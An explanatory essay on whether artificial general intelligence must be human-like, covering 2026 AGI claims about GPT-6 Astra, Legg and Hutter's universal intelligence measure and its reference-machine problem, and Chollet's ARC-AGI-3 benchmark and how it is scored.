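# Must artificial general intelligence be human-like?

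## The question and the words it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do what people need intelligence to do, and the term also refers to the machines themselves. Narrow AI is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, like a chess program that can only play chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system competent across a wide range of tasks. Researchers disagree about what other conditions an AGI must meet, including whether it must be like a human. Some hold that it must think, feel or want roughly as humans do, while others hold that a mind quite unlike ours could qualify if it were competent enough.

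### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, did not declare on the company's behalf that Astra was AGI, but Android Authority reported his own opinion: "For me personally, I do think we're there." He left users to judge for themselves. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Within days, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that AGI had arrived.

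Brockman hedged more than the headlines suggested. At the briefing, he conceded that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing", which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took as a sign that the term is now used mainly for marketing. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would agree on. He now thought that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold", which leaves each person to set their own threshold.

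Other experts set a higher threshold for AGI or doubted that a clear one existed. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quoted two of them. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and he expected to find trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge the claim against. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

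Both sides had the same test results. The most quoted came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system in an unfamiliar game-like environment, without instructions, to see whether it can work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of these environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard version, which discards the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9 per cent on a version that let it keep that reasoning. On AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business workflows, it scored 41.4 per cent. The foundation behind ARC-AGI-3 saw meaningful progress in the result but said, in a statement quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

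More scores would probably not have ended the argument, because no generally accepted test for AGI exists. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, pointed out that Brockman and Huang had named no definition, test or threshold. Walsh's comparison with an eight-year-old counts against Astra only if an AGI must do everything that people can do. A machine could fail a child's puzzle and still beat adults at most paid work, in which case Walsh and Brockman could both be right by their own standards.

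These were not the first such declarations. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had announced AGI in a 2023 essay, and a comment in *Nature* in February 2026 had argued that current models already qualify. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, did state his standard before applying it. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he asked whether a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, could match most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. He answered "almost", because the model still fell well behind people in parts of many tasks.

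### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that would match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Few people noticed, and the term spread from a second, independent coinage around 2002. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI research and wanted a less provocative title than their working one, *Real AI*. Goertzel asked his friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed the term. The book came out under that title in 2007.

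The researchers who adopted the name were a minority who had kept working through the lean years of the 1990s. Goertzel recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that anyone who talked then about building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". These researchers wanted to distinguish their goal from narrow programs, and they expected machines to surpass humans eventually. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". In this early usage, the name referred to a level of intelligence, and people could use it without assuming that a machine at that level would resemble a human.

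The meaning of "AGI" has since drifted. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or when they are really asking "does it have a soul or is it conscious?"

The best-known company definitions are closer to the early usage. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind describes it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Both definitions compare AI with humans by results. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would it take for AGI to have really arrived?"), observes that OpenAI does not list consciousness, emotion or human-style thinking among its conditions. Johnson objects to OpenAI's wording because what is "economically valuable" depends on wages, institutions and what a society chooses to reward, and she sees no reason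 why that should fix the threshold for general intelligence. Her objection does not depend on whether AGI must be human-like.

### Human-level and human-like

Much of the confusion comes from the word "like". Live Science describes the AGI era as one in which AI can "learn and reason like humans", which could mean as well as humans do or in the same way humans do. A human-level system performs as well as people, by whatever means, while a human-like system resembles people in how it thinks, feels or chooses its goals, however well it performs.

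Arithmetic supplies an example of each without the other. A pocket calculator divides faster and more reliably than any person, but its circuits work nothing like a schoolchild doing long division. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton (1978) described BUGGY, a program that reproduced the systematic mistakes pupils make in subtraction. One common mistake is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top, so that 52 − 17 comes out as 45 instead of 35. A program that follows this faulty rule is human-like in that it gets sums wrong just as a child does, but it is far worse at subtraction than a competent adult.

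Both machines are narrow, so generality must be another separate property. Musser makes the same point by contrasting calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text), which were barely articulate but general. Agüera y Arcas argues that these models became general in a way that people cannot. In humans language is a distinct faculty, and patients who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics or compose music. He finds no such clean separation in the models, which gain an open-ended range of other abilities by mastering language. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, denies that the models are general, because he thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than we do from far less reading. That standard requires learning more efficiently than humans, which a machine very unlike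 us could do.

The distinction also resolves an apparent contradiction in the Astra launch. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reported that while Huang was calling the model AGI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post about it titled "An Alien Mind". Huang's term describes what the system can do, while Pachocki's title describes what sort of thing it is, so both could be accurate unless AGI has to be human-like.

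### What AI researchers are trying to build

Whether human likeness matters depends partly on what a researcher is trying to achieve. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (first edition 1995) sorts the field's aims by whether they concern thought or action, and by whether the standard is human performance or rationality, which roughly means doing the right thing given what one knows.

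| | Humanly | Rationally |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | Reproduce the steps of human thought and check them against experiments on people | Draw correct conclusions by the rules of logic |
| **Acting** | Behave as a person would, the standard behind Alan Turing's conversational test of 1950 | Choose the action with the best expected outcome |

BUGGY belongs under thinking humanly, where a program would fail if it never made a pupil's mistakes. Russell and Norvig build their book around acting rationally. An engineer with that aim sees no virtue in human error and values human likeness only where it helps the machine choose well.

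The word "artificial" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either imitation or man-made. The philosopher John Haugeland, in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), explained the difference with two kinds of man-made diamond. A simulated diamond, made of glass for instance, only looks like a diamond. A synthetic diamond is made in a factory, but it is a real diamond with the same carbon lattice as a natural one. Haugeland thought the field was trying to manufacture genuine intelligence, so "synthetic intelligence" would be the better name for its goal. Someone who says that a chatbot only imitates thought is calling its intelligence simulated in Haugeland's sense.

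The comparison with diamonds is clear about fakes but less helpful for cases that are genuine but strange. A jeweller can settle whether a stone is a diamond because chemists agree that the carbon lattice makes it one. There is no agreed equivalent for intelligence. If the equivalent is the particular organisation of the human brain, a synthetic intelligence would have to copy that organisation. But many things are defined by what they do. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch share almost no parts, yet both are timepieces because they keep time.

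Functionalism is the view that what a mental state does makes it the state it is, so different materials can realise the same state. On this view, pain is whatever state typically results from damage to the body and leads to distress and efforts to escape the cause. A system made of silicon could then have mental states, just as a brain does. Critics reply that a system might do everything a mind does and still have no mental states. Even if functionalism is true, it does not settle whether AGI must be human-like, because the answer depends largely on how finely one describes the function. A description as broad as "solves unfamiliar problems" will fit far more systems than one that includes every human hesitation and slip, which will fit only human-like systems.

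### Four claims about likeness

People who say that AGI must be human-like, or who hear others say it, may have any of four claims in mind.

- **Yardstick:** human performance is the measure of whether a system is an AGI.
- **Evidence:** resemblance to humans is a reason to believe that a system is an AGI.
- **Route:** copying humans is the best way to build one.
- **Necessity:** a system that does not resemble humans cannot be an AGI.

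The company definitions quoted above express the yardstick claim, which specifies how well a system must perform but not how it must work. Similarly, horsepower compares an engine's power to a horse's without requiring the engine to work like a horse.

The evidence claim is that a human-like system is more likely to be generally intelligent than one that is not human-like. Humans are the only agreed example of general intelligence, so a system that solves problems by recognisably human steps may deserve more confidence than one that reaches the same answers by an obscure path. The claim can be true even if a system unlike humans has a substantial chance of being general, so it does not rule out a non-human AGI. Better evidence, such as a long record of success at unfamiliar tasks, can also outweigh a system's likeness to humans.

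The route claim is a prediction about engineering, that copying humans is the quickest way to build AGI. Its supporters might try to simulate a brain in detail, or to raise a machine as people raise a child. They could be right even if a slower way exists. In its stronger form, the claim is that copying humans is the *only* way that will ever work. A non-human AGI would then be impossible to build because of a fact about the world, and a single working example would refute the claim.

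Of the four claims, only the necessity claim makes a non-human AGI impossible by definition, because it includes likeness to humans in the meaning of the term. Suppose a machine does every kind of intellectual work as well as skilled people and learns new trades as quickly, but reasons in ways nobody can follow, has nothing like emotions and pursues goals no human shares. Someone who holds only the yardstick claim will call it an AGI. Someone who relied on resemblance as evidence will be surprised but will agree, and someone who believed in the human route will admit that another route existed. Only someone who holds the necessity claim can accept every fact about the machine's performance and still deny that it is an AGI.

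The necessity claim therefore needs its own argument, because support for the other three does not establish it. Moving from "we measure machines against people" to "machines must resemble people" without such an argument is anthropocentric bias, which means treating a feature that humans happen to have as a requirement for intelligence in general. The necessity claim could still be true, since some human features may turn out to be indispensable to any general intelligence. Finding out requires examining those features separately.

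Thought, emotion and goals each deserve examination. Thought covers how a system gets from a problem to an answer, including how it learns and what kinds of mistake it makes. Emotion covers two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a system has internal states that steer its attention, choice and learning as fear or curiosity steer ours, and whether it feels anything when it has them. Goals are the ends a system pursues, however skilled it is at pursuing them. A system can be like us in one of these respects without being like us in the others. A machine might reason much as we do and feel nothing, or it might have states that work like our emotions but use them to pursue an end that no person would choose.

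## Definitions of general intelligence that do not mention humans

The company definitions of AGI compare machines with people. Some researchers have instead tried to define general intelligence without mentioning people, so that one scale could cover a human, a crow and a computer. Whether they have succeeded matters for the necessity claim, because if such a definition captures what we mean by general intelligence, then likeness to humans is not part of that meaning, even though humans remain a useful comparison.

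### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, developed the best-known definition that does not mention humans with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) pointed out that tests designed for people are a poor guide to machine intelligence, because machines can have senses, bodies and surroundings totally unlike ours. They collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

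To put this into mathematics, they started with an agent that chooses actions and an environment that responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. Rewards can convey a task to a machine that may not understand language, just as a psychologist who cannot explain a task to a rat can feed the rat when it gets the task right. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a number of rounds and change its guess.

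Universal intelligence is an agent's average success over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more. In symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- **π** (pi) is the agent. It can be anything that chooses actions, including a person pressing buttons.
- **μ** (mu) is an environment, and **Σ** means that one adds up the results for every environment that a computer program could describe.
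- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself will do.
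- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, a single number between 0 and 1.

The weights have to be unequal, since there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but the correct answer on an intelligence test is 10. Under this weighting, an agent does better on average if it reasons by Occam's razor.

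*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Preferring simple hypotheses relies on an assumption about what the world is like. That assumption has served scientists well, but a definition that includes it gives a lower score to an agent suited to a more complex world.

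The formula does not refer to how the agent works inside. Legg and Hutter accept that an impractically large table of stored answers would count as intelligent if it did well in enough environments. They also hold that emotion and consciousness matter to the definition only if they measurably affect performance. The definition does not favour human goals either, because the environment sets the goal through its rewards.

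Generality matters a great deal on Legg and Hutter's scale. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it could only play chess, a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter observe that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. Even a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well would score higher than Deep Blue.

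Legg and Hutter did not assume that people would score near the top of their measure. Humans should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. They wondered whether some machine learning programs might already rival humans on this measure, and said it would take experiments to find out.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, X, Y and Z, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are then 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A does moderately in X and well in Y and Z. Agent B does well in X, poorly in Y and fails completely in Z.

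| | X (2 bits) | Y (3 bits) | Z (5 bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.03125 | |
| A's success | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | |
| A's success × weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 | **0.225** |
| B's success | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | |
| B's success × weight | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0 | **0.225** |

The two agents get the same score, although most people would probably call A more general. A's strong result in Z adds only 0.025, the same amount B gets from its weak result in Y. A single number doesn't show where each agent is strong or weak, so two equally intelligent agents, in this sense, may have little in common. One could be a human and the other a machine with quite different strengths.

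The bit counts in the table are invented. In the real definition they depend on the choice of computer, because the shortest program for an environment may be longer on one computer than on another, much as a recipe is longer for a cook who doesn't already know how to make a white sauce. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore requires a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. On another reference machine, Y might have the shorter program, so that X has 3 bits and Y has 2. The agents behave exactly as before, but A's total rises to 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.275 and B's falls to 0.1 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.15, so A now clearly beats B instead of tying with it.

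### How much depends on the reference machine

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple, and they admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to choose one.

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that without some restriction on the reference machine, the scores are "entirely subjective". In one of their constructions, the first button an agent presses determines whether it receives full reward for ever or none. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight, every agent that is certain to press the good button scores above 0.999, and every agent that is certain to press the bad one scores below 0.001, however well they do in other environments.

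The general results are just as awkward. Leike and Hutter show that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. They also show that the best possible agent, Hutter's theoretical ideal AIXI, can score near the minimum. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity, updates on what it observes and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It gets the maximum score on its own reference machine. But that machine can be chosen to give great weight to an environment where any departure from a fixed routine ends all future reward. AIXI will then follow the routine as long as it yields some reward, and if the routine is a bad one, AIXI will score very low on an ordinary reference machine.

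Changing the reference machine can greatly change the weights in the universal intelligence formula, even though a standard theorem limits the effect on complexity. The complexity of anything changes by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. That hardly matters for very long strings, but the formula gives most of the weight to environments with short programs, and each bit added or removed halves or doubles an environment's weight. The swap in the worked example changed the complexity of two environments by only one bit each. A ten-bit difference can change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

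Researchers have looked for a "natural" machine to settle which one to use. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to weight machines by how easily they imitate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. One could also require that the chosen machine and some standard machine each be able to imitate the other with a short program, but one would still have to choose the standard machine.

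The choice of reference machine need not bring back a human standpoint. Picking the machine with the fewest internal states, for example, would be arbitrary but not human-centred. In practice, though, human judgement has some influence, because researchers reject some machines for the rankings they produce. A scale that rates doing nothing as nearly the height of intelligence seems absurd to us because we formed our ideas of intelligence mainly by looking at people and animals.

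This is still much weaker than the necessity claim. Even if someone deliberately chose a reference machine on which everyday human surroundings had short programs, the formula would reward success in those surroundings however an agent achieved it. An alien intelligence that coped with them better than humans do would score higher. Humans would have influenced which tasks count, which is a version of the yardstick claim, but the definition would still not specify how an agent must think or feel. François Chollet, who designed the ARC benchmarks, argues that it is better to adopt a human reference point openly, a proposal that belongs with the human-based definitions.

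### From a definition to a test

Even with the reference machine fixed, nobody can work out an agent's exact score, because K cannot be computed. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for the job, one would have to rule out every shorter program. However long one waits, some of those will still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever stop. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their definition and say that one can only approximate K. Legg and Veness (2011) try to do this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but concede that building a practical test is not straightforward.

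Drawing a sample of environments and averaging an agent's results works poorly, as Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) explain in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*. A one-bit environment would come up in half of all draws, and very complex environments would hardly ever come up. Many of the simple ones would also be useless because they give the same reward whatever the agent does. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises a similar objection to the definition itself. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. An agent that masters every environment under some complexity limit and fails at every one above it is not obviously more intelligent than one that does fairly well throughout.

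Researchers in Valencia and Melbourne nevertheless pursued tests for any subject, whether human, animal or machine, under the name *universal psychometrics*. Their earlier attempt was the C-test, in which the subject continues series of letters. In an easy item, a, d, g, j leads to m. In a harder one, a, a, z, c, y, e, x leads to g, because two series alternate. The difficulty of each item is calculated using a computable stand-in for K that adds a penalty for running time. When people took the C-test, their scores agreed closely with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But other work then showed that fairly simple programs could score respectably on IQ tests, and nobody thought those programs intelligent. From this the researchers had learned that a test can be a good measure among people, who all bring a general mind to it, but provide very little information about a program that can do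 nothing else.

A subject's score also depends on how it takes the test. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could produce words only slowly and with special equipment. Conventional tests would have rated him badly, although he had difficulty communicating, not thinking. Animal researchers have the same worry. Legg and Hutter note that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by their other senses. A visual test would therefore underrate them. A universal test would need to keep the problem the same and change only how the subject perceives it and responds.

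### Twenty people and a learning program

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed a test that an examiner could stop at any time, with more time giving a more reliable result. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version, without the flexible stopping, to 20 people and a program. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teaching staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates from experience how much reward each action will bring in each situation.

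Each test had seven exercises, on spaces of three to nine connected cells. The subject moved from cell to cell, as did two other characters, Good and Evil, who left positive and negative rewards in the cells they visited. Good and Evil each repeated a pattern of moves. The subject was not told which was which, and had to work out whom to follow and whom to avoid. The smallest space allowed 20 moves and the largest 80, with 350 moves across all seven. Rewards ran from −1 to 1, and a subject moving at random could expect to average 0.

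The designers tried to make the interface favour neither side. The program received the contents of the cells as data, while people saw coloured squares with neutral symbols for the characters, because a skull and crossbones for Evil would have revealed its role. Upward and downward arrows showed good and bad rewards, so that people would not have to decode numbers.

The program averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. The number of cells did not significantly affect the scores either. Both the program and the people did worse as the patterns that Good and Evil followed grew more complex, and the correlation was stronger for the program (−0.44, against −0.26 for people). The researchers estimated the complexity of each pattern by compressing it as one would a computer file.

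Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was probably not general enough, since they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent and the scores failed to show the real difference between it and people. They did count it a success that people and a program could take the same test. They also listed reasons for caution: the sample was small, Good and Evil never reacted to what the subject did, and they had tuned the program for this kind of space by trying 400 combinations of settings. People also carried over memories from one exercise to the next, while the program started afresh.

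Their reasoning is sensible but awkward, because they set out to measure intelligence without taking humans as the standard, then blamed the test when humans failed to win. Someone who took the definition strictly could reply that people may be less general than they suppose, a possibility that Legg and Hutter had left open. A better defence of the researchers' verdict is that nine cells and a repeating pattern leave no room for language, long-term planning or knowledge from other fields. A test that omits so much covers a narrow range of environments by anybody's standard, and this argument does not require humans to come first. Still, it is hard to check a universal test without a case on which everyone already agrees, and everyone uses humans as that case.

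### Adaptation with too little knowledge and time

Pei Wang, another early AGI researcher, also defines intelligence without mentioning humans, but he differs from Legg and Hutter on what it is. In 1995 he defined it as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". He means that the system has finite computing power, must respond in real time, and must handle evidence and tasks that nobody prepared it for. A program that sorts a list by a fixed, guaranteed method is useful but not intelligent in this sense, because it never has to learn or to manage with too little knowledge or too few resources.

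AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible on Legg and Hutter's scale (given the right reference machine), but Wang's condition excludes it because it needs unlimited computation. Legg and Hutter object that including resource limits in a definition is either unnecessary or wrong. If every real system has limits, a definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. And if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

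The rat is a good objection to the view that intelligence is output per unit of brain, but Wang makes a different claim. He holds that intelligence is a way of coping with scarcity, so a being that never ran short of anything would have no use for it. The disagreement has little effect on which machines count as intelligent, since every machine people can build runs short of time and knowledge. It has more effect on how to assess them, since Legg and Hutter would look at how well a system performs and Wang at whether it keeps adapting.

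Wang's *What Do You Mean by "AI"?* (2008) distinguishes five ways an AI might resemble a human mind.

| Respect | What the machine has in common with a human mind |
|---|---|
| Structure | It is organised like a brain |
| Behaviour | It says and does what a person would |
| Capability | It solves problems that people need intelligence to solve |
| Function | It has the same faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and learning |
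| Principle | It follows the same general rule in deciding what to do |

These are separate goals, and work towards one may do little for another. Deep Blue matched a person's capability at chess without having the structure of a brain or most of the faculties of a mind. Wang's own aim is for machines to work on the same principle as human minds, which he takes to be adaptation under scarcity. Animals share this principle, so calling it human-like would be misleading. Wang expects a machine that followed it to behave differently from us because its body and history would be different.

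Goertzel's position is the most explicit. In 2006 he defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". This is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition, but he stresses complexity, while their formula gives most weight to simple environments. In a 2014 survey of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence*, he wrote that AGI is an abstract notion with no intrinsic tie to any human characteristics beyond general intelligence. He contrasted it with "human-level" AI, an idea he thought openly anthropomorphic because it compares machines with people on a single scale. His view fits the early usage of the term "AGI", though he cannot decide alone what it should cover now.

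### Recent proposals and a recent critique

Image generators and chatbots have prompted a new objection to universal intelligence. Ng (2025) argues in *On the Definition of Intelligence* that the formula is hard to apply to a system that produces pictures, because such a system often has no clear environment, goal or reward. Ng instead defines intelligence as the ability to generate further examples of a concept from given ones, a definition meant to be "species-agnostic". Given a horse as an example of something that carries people, an intelligent system might generate a car.

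To make this exact, Ng imagines a panel of judges (people or programs) who score the original examples and the new ones. The system counts as intelligent with respect to the concept, within a tolerance ε, if no judge's overall scores for the two sets differ by more than ε. General intelligence then means doing this for a wide range of concepts. Ng does not require consciousness or even the ability to learn. The Turing test is a special case in which the concept is human conversation and the judges are human.

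The proposal shows that imitating people is one task among many. But the result depends on who picks the concepts and the judges, which is another form of the reference-machine problem. Ng says that the concepts we notice and study tend to be those that meet human needs, though other surroundings would favour other concepts. Another problem is that a system that only returns the examples it received will satisfy any judge perfectly, because its output is identical to those examples. Ng is willing to count methods that rely on memory as intelligent, but few people would want to count a system that only copies.

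Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that the search for an absolute definition is a mistake. On this view, "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until one specifies a family of tasks, how often each kind of task comes up, how to score performance, and how much time, memory and computing power the system may use. Small changes in the mix of tasks can reverse the verdict. Suppose a system must pass 95 per cent of tasks to qualify, and it passes 95.5 per cent. If the share of tasks it fails rises by one percentage point, its score drops to 94.5 per cent and it no longer counts as an AGI, even though the system itself has not changed.

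Majumdar argues that putting humans into the definition does not help, and calls "human-level intelligence" a sociological comparison. People differ enormously from one another, and nobody has agreed on which of their tasks count or how to combine the results. People are also not general in any absolute sense, since they are adapted to a particular range of natural and cultural surroundings and fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine. Anyone who declares a machine to be an AGI should therefore specify a list of tasks and a budget. Even if the list is full of human concerns, as it would be for a company selling office software, a machine with nothing human about it could complete every task.

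## Definitions that use humans as the measure

Anyone who defines general intelligence without mentioning people still has to decide which tasks count. François Chollet thinks researchers should make that decision openly and choose the tasks that people can learn. Several other definitions measure machines against people, but they differ in which people they use and what they measure. All of them rely on the yardstick claim, and one or two also implicitly require the machine to resemble us.

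### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to the habit of judging AI by its skill at particular tasks, such as board games. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can bring a system to any level of skill at a fixed task without making it able to do anything else. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game, using an ability that could also be used to learn many other things. Chollet calls it "overly anthropocentric" to assume the same of a machine.

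This is also Chollet's answer to AI researchers who complain that whenever a machine masters something, critics change the standard and say it wasn't real thinking. He largely sides with the critics. In his view, the people who wrote the chess program showed intelligence in working out how to write it, and the program is only the product of that intelligence.

He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Measuring this requires knowing the range of tasks, how much each task differs from what the system has met before, what knowledge the system started with (its *priors*) and how much experience it needed. Roughly, a system scores higher the further it has to generalise, and lower the more priors and experience it draws on. Suppose two students pass the same Portuguese exam after a hundred hours of lessons, but one of them grew up speaking Spanish. They have the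 same skill and the same experience of Portuguese, but the one who did not grow up speaking Spanish learned more efficiently, because they started with less relevant knowledge.

A comparison between people and machines is fair only if both start with the same priors, or if the tester at least states what they are. Chollet chose priors as close as possible to those people have from birth, which developmental psychologists call core knowledge. It includes the expectation that objects persist, some elementary geometry and the idea that certain things act on purpose. A puzzle that requires only core knowledge gives little advantage to a well-read adult or a machine trained on the internet. Chollet says his test measures "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence", where "fluid" refers to solving new problems rather than using stored knowledge.

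In Chollet's definition, "human-like" describes the starting knowledge and the choice of tasks, but he does not require a machine to learn by the same steps as a child. His test could still underrate a non-human mind. A creature born with a sense of magnetic fields but no notion of an object would do badly on his puzzles, however quickly it learned in its own surroundings. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of general intelligence than a low score is of its absence.

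One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. The *Nature* comment of February 2026, which philosophers debated in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, argues that a chess master who needed ten years to reach mastery is as good a player as one who needed a single year. That is true of chess, but if both masters had to take up an unfamiliar game, the fast learner would be more likely to do well, and people expect an AGI to handle tasks nobody prepared it for.

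### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The main application of Chollet's idea is now ARC-AGI-3, the set of games on which GPT-6 Astra did so well in September. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts a system as an AGI if it can learn every skill that people can, just as efficiently. The foundation built 135 games. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player has at most five keys, an undo button and a click. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players need only core knowledge. Later levels combine lessons from earlier ones.

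To score each level, the foundation divides the number of moves a human needed by the number the machine needed and squares the result. A machine that takes twice as many moves as the human gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1/15 for the first level to 5/15 for the last. A machine that finishes only the first three levels, taking twice as many moves as the human on each, therefore scores 6/15 × 1/4, or 10 per cent.

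*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that these rules let a machine compute for as long as it likes between moves without penalty. The ARC Prize Foundation considered other resources, including time, computing power and the amount of data, and calls its decision to count only moves "opinionated".

Whether a machine learns as efficiently as a person depends partly on whether efficiency is measured by experience, such as the number of moves made in a game, or by cost. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra at its highest setting used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The corresponding run on 55 private games cost roughly $17,300, or about $315 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

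Scores rose very quickly over six months:

| Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Official | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, by July | Official | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Official | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness preserves only the notes a model writes down, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the record when it gets too long. With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on the reasoning effort the testers allowed. With the Provider Adapter harness, its score was always at least 96.7 per cent. Poor memory between moves seems to have limited Astra's score much more than weak reasoning did.

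ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness, which also lets the organization compare different companies' models on equal terms. But the other harness looks fairer for comparing machines with people, because human testers did not have to forget their reasoning after every move. Chollet has accepted part of this argument. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out software made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer.

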